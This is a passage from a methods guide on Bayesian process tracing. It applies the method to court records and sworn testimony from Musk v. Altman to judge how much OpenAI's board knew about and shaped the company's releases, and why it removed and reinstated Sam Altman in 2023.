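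The probability of two items of evidence together equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Multiplying their ratios as if the items were independent ignores any dependence between them. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman counted similar statements from a former president and a finance ministry official as one item, because the two speakers had presumably discussed the reform at length and shared a view of it.

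Shared sources can be hard to spot. Bennett and Checkel warn that documents, press coverage and interviews may all originate with one or a few people who want observers to believe a particular account. Different dates do not show that sources are independent, because a person interviewed in December may be repeating an article from May. It helps to ask each person how they know. Two directors who attended the same meeting are partly independent, since either could have contradicted the other, so the second account adds evidence, but less than the first.

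A different kind of evidence helps more than additional evidence of the same kind. Bennett and Checkel illustrate this with the example of identifying a duck. After a few quacks, watching how the animal walks or flies is more informative than listening to a thousand more. Similarly, if two accounts of a board meeting agree, an engineering schedule would probably be more useful than a third account.

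Researchers also need to record testimony carefully. Fairfield and Charman advise them to write "this person stated that the board stopped the launch", not "the board stopped the launch". Here they disagree with Beach and Pedersen's practical guide, *Process-Tracing Methods*, which they say has researchers estimate a source's accuracy separately from the hypotheses they are testing. They argue that this cannot work in general because whether a statement is accurate depends on which hypothesis is true. For example, a director who helped to stop a launch has little reason to hide it, but a director who did nothing, and whom critics have called passive, has a reason to claim to have helped.

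People are more convincing when they speak against their own interests. Bennett and Checkel give the example of Warren Buffett arguing that rich Americans should pay more tax. A sales chief's complaint that the committee delayed the company by six weeks is therefore better evidence than the same statement from the committee's chair.

### The four grades

Each claimed intervention receives one of four grades, according to the evidence for the five links from the body being informed to the change lasting:

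- Shown: direct evidence covers every link. For the link between the body's position and the changed decision, this includes a smoking gun, such as a message from the time in which a manager gives the committee's demand as the reason. The researcher has also checked the main rival explanations and found that none accounts for the change nearly as well.
- Likely: dated evidence establishes that the body knew of the decision and opposed management's plan, and that a change followed. The reason for the change rests on timing or on one interested source, or else the researcher could not check a serious rival.
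- Undetermined: the evidence fits the claim and at least one rival about equally well, or there is no evidence either way on an essential link.
- Unlikely: the claim fails a hoop test, or the evidence clearly favours a rival.

The grades describe the evidence, so they do not correspond exactly to probabilities, and a sceptic and an enthusiast who start from different priors can agree on them. A claim supported only by the press release is "undetermined", even though its probability is only 0.22, because the press release is almost no test of it. "Unlikely" is for claims that the evidence counts against. The minute alone would be enough to grade the claim "likely".

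A claim's grade can be no higher than that of its weakest link. Even five fairly strong links leave real doubt, because if each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If the company later reversed the decision, the claim fails only on the last link, and the verdict should make this clear. If the decision is less than a year old, the verdict can cover the first four links and leave the fifth open.

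In the earlier example of a model released six weeks late, the committee is unlikely to have caused the delay, because the chips would not have arrived in time anyway. The claim that the committee added outside testing is at least likely, and would count as shown if the managers' emails from the days before the committee met contained no sign that they had already chosen the testing.

### Objections to the method

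Critics often object that the numbers are invented, and Fairfield and Charman largely concede this. They write that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into exact probabilities, that precise figures may only disguise vagueness, and that giving a range just moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. The method is also laborious. Their analysis of the Chilean reform ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others. They found that a day or two of intensive teaching was not enough for people to apply the method well, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argued that the method's advocates had neither given researchers clear instructions nor faced up to its pitfalls. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied with a much more favourable view in *Understanding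 Bayesianism* and tried to clarify how to handle several rival hypotheses at once.

The best reply to the objection is that researchers make these judgments whether or not they write them down, as Bennett (2022) argues in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book. Someone who writes that a minute "strongly suggests" an intervention has already judged how often such minutes exist when no intervention took place.

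Numbers also make it easier for others to find the judgment they dispute. With the minute alone, a prior of 0.05 leads to a probability of 0.61, a prior of 0.2 to 0.88 and a prior of 0.5 to 0.97. If committees often make demands that change nothing, so that the minute has a probability of 0.1 when the claim is false, a prior of 0.2 leads to only 0.43. Two people who disagree about the case should therefore argue mainly about how often such demands are ineffective, and perhaps look for examples. Fairfield and Charman think explicit numbers are most useful for finding disagreements like this one, and help little when the evidence is overwhelming or very weak. That is a good reason to do the arithmetic on contested items and give the verdict in words.

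Another objection is that analysts can choose their tests after they see the evidence. In one of Collier's own examples, from "Silver Blaze", a suspect is a timid man and the victim died from a savage blow. If an analyst assumes that timid people never commit savage murders, the suspect fails a hoop test. If the analyst assumes only that they rarely do, his timidity is a straw in the wind. Similarly, an admirer of a safety committee could call a sharp question in the minutes a smoking gun, while a critic would see it as a normal part of a director's job.

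The remedy is for the researcher to write down what each explanation predicts before opening the files: who should have known what, who should have objected, and in what order. Bennett and Checkel recommend doing this for all the main rival explanations, because researchers tend to favour one from the start and bring in the others only to deal with facts it cannot explain. Checkel once used interviews and public documents to predict how members of small groups inside international organisations had influenced each other, and meeting minutes released later confirmed the predictions. Someone studying an AI developer could do the same by publishing predictions about sealed court exhibits before a judge unseals them.

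Under Bayes' rule, a researcher can in principle test an explanation on the same evidence that suggested it, because the probability of a document under an explanation is the same whether the researcher thought of the explanation before or after reading the document. But people who already know what a document contains are poor judges of how surprising it should have been. Bennett and Checkel therefore allow a researcher to draw an explanation from a case and test it on the same case, provided the test uses evidence independent of whatever suggested the explanation.

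Researchers should hold rival explanations to the same standard of evidence as the claim that a governance body changed the decision. A researcher who insists on a signed delivery record before believing that chips were late should not accept an unnamed source's word that the committee intervened. Some rivals may take less time to test than others, since one document may be enough to dismiss them.

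The last common objection, that one case does not generalise, is mostly correct. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the development institute IIED, states that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Bennett's review treats generalising from single cases as an open question.

Explaining a single event also depends on general knowledge. In Van Evera's example, a rooster's crowing before dawn cannot explain today's sunrise, because crowing does not cause sunrises in general. Researchers know much less about what AI developers' safety committees generally do, so any prior probability for a new case is partly a guess.

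A single well-documented case of a board holding back a profitable model would refute the claim that no board ever will. Bennett and Checkel add that a case is most informative when its outcome was least expected. For example, if a committee with the express power to halt releases let through a model that its own members had called unsafe, there would be reason to expect less from bodies that can only elect directors or give advice.

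## Reading court records and sworn testimony

Companies seldom publish board minutes, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over records and their executives to testify under oath. The most informative example for an AI developer is Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Musk v. Altman, which a federal court in Oakland, California, tried in spring 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and later started a rival, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The board's dealings with Altman were a side issue, raised largely because Musk's lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal to argue that jurors should not believe him, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported.

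### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Musk's lawyers obtained emails, text messages and Brockman's private notes from 2017, which they call a diary. The notes are candid, probably because Brockman did not expect outsiders to read them. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces a ruling in which the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted them at length. After Altman and Brockman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were forming a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

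Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. A court reporter records every word, and lawyers for all parties can ask questions. A company must choose someone to testify on its behalf if the other side requests it. OpenAI's representative testified that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company created in 2019.

In cross-examination at trial, lawyers can compare a witness's answers with their earlier deposition. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, often gave slightly different answers on the stand than in her deposition. Zilis explained that she now recalled certain messages because she had since reviewed the documents many times.

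Knowingly lying under oath about something that matters to the case is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. But prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false, and a claimed lapse of memory is very hard to disprove. The threat of prosecution probably deters witnesses from inventing events more than from shading their accounts.

The public sees a document only if somebody files it with the court or shows it at trial, and no judge has ordered it sealed. The Verge (2026) reported that before this trial the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. It also kept a running list of the trial exhibits, beginning with a June 2015 email exchange between Altman and Musk. Evidence can also come out by accident. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial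 To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document during his cross-examination, which allowed wide-ranging evidence about his $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI.

Pretrial orders are easy to misread. OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion. So when she wrote that Musk had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest early investor, knew of wrongdoing, she meant only that a jury could reasonably believe Microsoft knew. The order is more reliable on background facts, which she describes as undisputed unless she notes otherwise.

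A judge's ruling also helps readers find relevant testimony, because judges cite depositions by page and line. OpenAI relied on pages 76 and 77 of Musk's deposition, where he said he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Gonzalez Rogers compared that passage with page 86, where Musk said he had agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its nonprofit mission would continue. Someone who read only the passage OpenAI cited would have thought the point was settled.

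### What stays hidden

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. If directors ask a law firm whether they may dismiss their chief executive, the company can usually refuse to disclose the answer. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a director who told a lawyer about a launch must still say, if asked, when she first heard of it. Companies often hire law firms to run internal investigations, and may then claim privilege over the findings. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the events of 2023 was that the firm OpenAI hired to investigate them had not, in her view, told the public what really happened.

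Most documents from discovery never reach the public. Courts routinely issue protective orders, which let each side's lawyers read the other's confidential papers but not publish them. A party that files such papers can ask the judge to seal them, or file a public version with passages blacked out, as OpenAI did with its 2025 motion. Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint sealing request in January, noting that much of the material had no bearing on the motions before her. She said she would reconsider if they used the same documents at trial. A redaction is poor evidence that a passage contains something damaging.

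The claims also limit what witnesses discuss. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified for the defence. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he described the company's safety teams, which have about 200 people, and said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." KTVU's account does not mention whether his committee had ever halted a release, the question he had declined to answer in an interview the year before.

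Most civil cases end before trial, often in a settlement, and the documents then usually stay in the lawyers' files. If Musk and OpenAI had settled in 2025, the public would probably never have seen any of Toner's deposition. Court records also over-represent disputes. A board that quietly persuades managers to run another test gives nobody a reason to sue, so the most successful interventions may be especially unlikely to appear in court records.

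### The trial and its outcome

In January 2026, four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman survived: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment. KTVU reported that by closing arguments the jury was considering only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

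Musk, Altman, Brockman, Zilis and Kolter testified in person. Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, were among the most important witnesses on how Altman dealt with the board and senior staff, but jurors saw them only in recorded depositions. Recordings are less useful to researchers because lawyers choose which parts the jury sees, and nobody can ask the witness about evidence that came out after the deposition.

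On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was two or three years, depending on the claim, counted from when the plaintiff discovered or should have discovered the alleged wrong. Musk sued in August 2024. He argued that he had learned the full truth only in 2023, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had already known enough for years.

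The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she adopted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that courts rarely use advisory juries and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

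The jurors answered only the questions on the verdict form about when Musk knew enough to sue. They could have reached the same answer however much OpenAI's directors knew about the company's launches, so the verdict is not evidence for or against any claim about what the board did.

Both sides claimed that the verdict decided more than it did. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors had determined that the lawsuit was an "after-the-fact contrivance", a question they had not been asked. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jury had not decided either. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned a donor's rights, and might have left open what the directors knew.

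### Grading a statement

Testimony under oath varies a great deal in value, and six questions help to grade it:

1. Did the witness see or hear the event, or learn of it from somebody else? Courts call second-hand reports hearsay and exclude many of them. One answer can be first-hand on one point and hearsay on another. Expert witnesses may know nothing first-hand. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, gave opinions about OpenAI's conduct on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.
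2. Did the witness make the statement at the time or recall it years later? Brockman wrote some of his notes within days of the events, while Toner's deposition in 2025 covered events from 2022. Written records from the time can still be one-sided. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist said that he had prepared a memo about Altman after outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. The memo is early evidence, but he wrote it to support a case.
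3. Does the statement help or hurt the person making it? Statements against a witness's own interest deserve more trust.
4. Does anything independent support it? Lawyers often say that it does. In closing, Eddy told jurors that "all the documents" corroborated Altman. Three days earlier, the reporter of Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) could not point to a smoking-gun document for either side.
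5. Which side asked the question? Lawyers ask their own witnesses for helpful answers, so a concession to the opposing side counts for more. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called, conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.
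6. Does the quotation come from a transcript or from a reporter typing in court? When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so" in KTVU's account and "I think so" in that of The Mendocino Voice (2026). Here the difference is harmless, but no argument should depend on the exact wording of a live report.

A researcher also has to separate a witness's testimony from the wording of a lawyer's question. When Molo asked Altman whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", Altman said he was "not aware of it in those words". In The Mendocino Voice's report of her deposition, McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" dishonest behaviour. Molo's wording is close to hers but is his own. Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that day that lawyers' questions are not facts,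 and the same caution applies to a lawyer's phrase in a headline.

No formula combines the six answers, but together they help a researcher estimate how likely the witness would have been to give the same testimony if it were false. That probability is the hardest part of a likelihood ratio to judge.

### Whether the board knew about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In her deposition, Toner said she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Altman and Brockman were also directors, so the claim that news reports drew from her account, that the board learned of the launch from social media, cannot be literally true. The claim to test is that nobody told the outside directors before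 the launch.

Toner is an excellent witness to what she herself did not know, but a weaker one to what other directors knew, unless they told her. She voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat when he returned, so evidence that he kept information from directors helps to justify her vote. But her statement that she had grown used to being uninformed reflects poorly on her as a director, so she also had a reason not to make it.

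The exact wording also matters, because a board that hears little is different from one that hears nothing. In the live coverage by Robertson and colleagues, Toner said the board was not "very informed". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quoted her as saying the board was not "informed". The transcript would settle what she said, and the excerpts unsealed before the trial are the place to start.

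Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch made "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. She has a much larger stake in the case than Toner does. She was originally Musk's co-plaintiff, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported, and his lawyers represented her at trial. But she sent Altman a warm message of support just after Toner and the others dismissed him, so the two women were not obviously on the same side in 2023.

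Toner's and Zilis's accounts support each other, but less than two independent reports would. Toner had told the Twitter story on a podcast in 2024, so Zilis could have known what Toner would say. A December 2022 email from Zilis complaining to Altman would be better evidence than either woman's recollection, because she would have written it before anyone was trying to win a lawsuit.

Altman told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and regretted "misunderstandings". The Mendocino Voice reported that he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. Those answers are about his intentions. Neither outlet reported him saying that he had told the outside directors about ChatGPT in advance, though saying so would have helped him if it were true.

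If Altman had emailed the outside directors before the launch, OpenAI would have had the message and a reason to show it to the jury. If there was a 50% chance that its lawyers would have used such an email, finding none in the complete exhibit list would double the odds that the directors were not told. The 50% estimate should not be much higher, because the launch was not central to Musk's claims and the lawyers may not have thought the email worth their time.

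The evidence that nobody told the outside directors is therefore fairly strong. There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and managers may not have thought it needed the board's attention. Either way, the board's oversight is unlikely to have shaped ChatGPT's release, because that claim fails the hoop test of whether the board knew beforehand.

Zilis's testimony is consistent with a narrower claim, that the directors' complaints made management tell them earlier about later releases. Board papers from early 2023 could support this claim if they included a briefing on GPT-4 before its launch that March. The other testimony is evidence against it. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and the directors would have had less reason for those doubts if they had begun to receive early and reliable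 notice.

### The safety board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. It was part of the companies' release process, so it was not a governance body. But directors who rely on such reviews need to know whether they took place, and accounts given at the trial conflicted on this.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she said no when asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

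Murati's answer is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but second-hand evidence of what the legal department had decided, because she learned that from Kwon. It is even weaker evidence that Altman lied. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, wrote that Murati testified to a lie by Altman, but he could have misunderstood the lawyers. Only evidence of what they had told him would rule that out.

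Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to criticise OpenAI. But she wanted Altman back after the board dismissed him in 2023. She testified that her complaint was about "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. That answer makes her more credible because it did not help Musk's case that OpenAI had neglected its mission. It also makes her testimony weak evidence that she thought the model was dangerous.

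Murati's conversation with Kwon does not establish whether the model was released without a safety review. Two other accounts contradict each other, and neither is testimony about whether the review happened. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a brief rewrite of other coverage, states that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. In questioning the expert Schizer, Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, probably the same model, without a safety review. Molo was putting an assumption to Schizer, who replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

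The deployment of GPT-4 in India is a separate dispute, and evidence about one should not count towards the other. TechCrunch described the deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. CryptoRank carried almost the same sentence, so the two reports count as one source. The sentence is background written by the reporter, not a witness's answer. Campbell was concerned about precedent. She thought the model posed no major risk, but wanted the company to have safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". She worked on a different team, so she may have known about the India release only from colleagues.

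Passing the safety board's review may not have meant much in the early days. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", since there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. A researcher would therefore want the test results the safety board saw as well as its approvals.

It is unclear whether the joint board's review changed any release. The most useful record would be the board's own log, showing when each model arrived and any approval date and conditions, compared with the dates customers first had access. For the model Murati described, an approval dated before release would refute Molo's allegation, even if Altman was wrong about the legal advice.

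## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later. This is the clearest known case of a board using its power at an AI developer. The records are unusually full because Musk's lawsuit produced signed documents, private text messages and sworn accounts from people on both sides.

The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. If Altman and Brockman both opposed a dismissal, it needed the votes of all four others.

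### Complaints and a 52-page memo

Complaints about Altman's management went back at least a year before his removal. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wrote a list of them and apparently gave it to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She also asked Altman to bring concerns about her work directly to her, so that she would not hear of them from others.

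Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time he did not think a removal could succeed. He was waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Those departures help explain the timing of the vote, so events in the week before it may not have been the cause.

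According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. After some discussion, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He then wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors. He kept it from Altman because he felt Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away, and he used a form of disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not obtained by the time of the deposition.

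The memo is strong evidence of what the directors had read but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one passage, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap about it, or speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the centre of the memo's complaint about a skipped safety review. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.

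It is unclear how long Sutskever took to collect the evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he told the jury he had spent about a year gathering it. In his deposition, he said he had considered removing the chief executive for a year, but collected the screenshots once the directors asked. A year of collecting would suggest a much more careful process than a quick search through a colleague's messages. The deposition is the safer guide because it is a verbatim record, whereas Reuters paraphrased his testimony.

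The outside directors also had complaints. McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", according to The Mendocino Voice. Toner's seat was also in dispute. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. According to TechCrunch, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

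### The dismissal

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the decision the next day in a public statement (OpenAI, 2023). The directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered the board's ability to do its job, and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned in protest.

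The directors said Altman's dismissal followed "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI, found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and had not conducted a full inquiry, warned important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors may well have deliberated at length among themselves, but they did not put the evidence to anyone who might dispute it.

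### Four days in November

Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

According to Sutskever, executives told the directors at a meeting after Altman's dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. She had a point legally, since the directors' duty was to the mission, but it was probably a terrible thing to say to executives whose support the board needed.

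The board had counted on Murati's support but did not get it. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors were a significant factor in the decision, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman.

That day the board announced that it "firmly stands by its decision". Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she would not sign what was apparently this statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" and would not change their minds.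 Altman asked why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. That night the board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch.

After Nadella offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he said he "deeply regrets" his part in the removal. In 2026, he told the jury that he had backtracked to keep the company from being destroyed.

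With Altman and Brockman off the board, the other directors still held three of its four seats after Sutskever changed sides. They could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman, but on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to take him back. Toner said the following month that someone had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore him (Fortune, 2023), so at least one of the three felt personally pressured.

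Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new initial board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. California Insider reported that he gave a more formal account when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, saying that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed the new one.

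### The call with Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on Saturday, or Sunday at the latest. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was probably the most supportive.

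Toner disputed this publicly when the deposition came out. The Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she "made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disputing that anyone besides Sutskever supported a merger. The Institute also reports that Sutskever said she suggested it. He did not say this in the deposition, where he said he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

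Sutskever's confirmation at trial that the talks took place adds little to his deposition, because both came from him. Toner's account is better evidence for the talks, since she accepted that there had been a call but disputed who arranged it and who liked the idea. Their conflicting accounts are still the only evidence of whether the other directors favoured a merger. Notes of the board's own call about the proposal would be the best way to settle it.

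OpenAI's lawyers used the merger proposal to suggest that the directors had dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to a rival. They asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. If the directors had planned this, there should be signs of the plan from before 16 November. Sutskever's account puts the proposal after the dismissal, and the directors appointed Murati and then Shear to replace Altman. Sutskever, whose vote the majority needed, was "very unhappy" about the merger. The board would also have had reason to take a call about a merger after the dismissal, because it was short of leaders.

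### Whether the board changed the decision

The board got its information from Sutskever and Murati, not from Altman. Four directors signed the decision to remove him. This went against management's plan, since Altman intended to stay and spent the weekend trying to return. The board did change the outcome for four days, during which OpenAI had other chief executives.

The usual rival explanations for Altman's removal do not fit. Investors and most of the staff wanted him to stay, and nothing in the testimony suggests pressure from a government or a court. OpenAI's headline about a "leadership transition" resembled a notice of a departure by agreement, but the text below it said that the board had lost confidence in him.

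Altman would have remained in charge without the board. A better objection is that one group of managers used the board against another. Murati supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever wrote the memo and cast a necessary vote. But neither had the power as a manager to dismiss Altman. Sutskever could vote because he was a director, and he needed three directors from outside the company to agree.

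The removal lasted less than a week. The same kind of tracing shows that the staff and Microsoft probably overturned it. The directors stood by the removal in their Sunday statement, before the staff letter arrived, and did what the letter asked two days later. Sutskever said he changed his position because of the threat to the company. Comparable statements from the other three directors would complete the case.

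### Why the directors acted

The directors gave much the same reason on the day of the removal, in the Sunday statement and under oath. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described similar doubts. The same few people repeating a reason is only modest evidence for it, so the outside review matters more.

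OpenAI published a summary of that review in March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors' public post accurately gave their reasons. This confirms what the directors believed about Altman's candour, but does not establish whether they were right.

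WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". People often read the summary as clearing Altman, but a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that requires removal, so this finding does not show that the dismissal was a mistake.

The review has two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check which documents support the sentence on safety. And the committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers, who joined the board as part of Altman's return and had reason to welcome a finding that the quarrel was about trust, not dangerous products. But some of the published findings were awkward for Altman, which makes a whitewash less likely.

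Some evidence suggests that safety was involved in the removal. In a section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a model needed a safety review. McCauley worried that the board's oversight was failing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Murati texted Altman that weekend that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Murati was not a director, but she had just talked to the directors and was not writing with a trial in mind.

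If the directors had acted over a dangerous product, they would probably have named it or told Altman's successor to hold it back. In the reported testimony, they complained that they had not been told about ChatGPT's launch, but did not say they would have stopped it. They chose Murati as successor, who already led research, product and safety, and praised her for that experience. She said under oath that her own criticisms were "completely management related". Toner and McCauley testified in a lawsuit where testimony that safety drove the vote would have helped Musk's side, and both had a reputation to repair among people who care about safety. Their emphasis on honesty is therefore quite strong evidence against a safety dispute in the narrow sense.

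More plausibly, the directors thought they could not oversee safety, or anything else, under a chief executive they did not believe. This is consistent with WilmerHale's finding and with the directors' Sunday statement that Altman's lack of transparency undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required.

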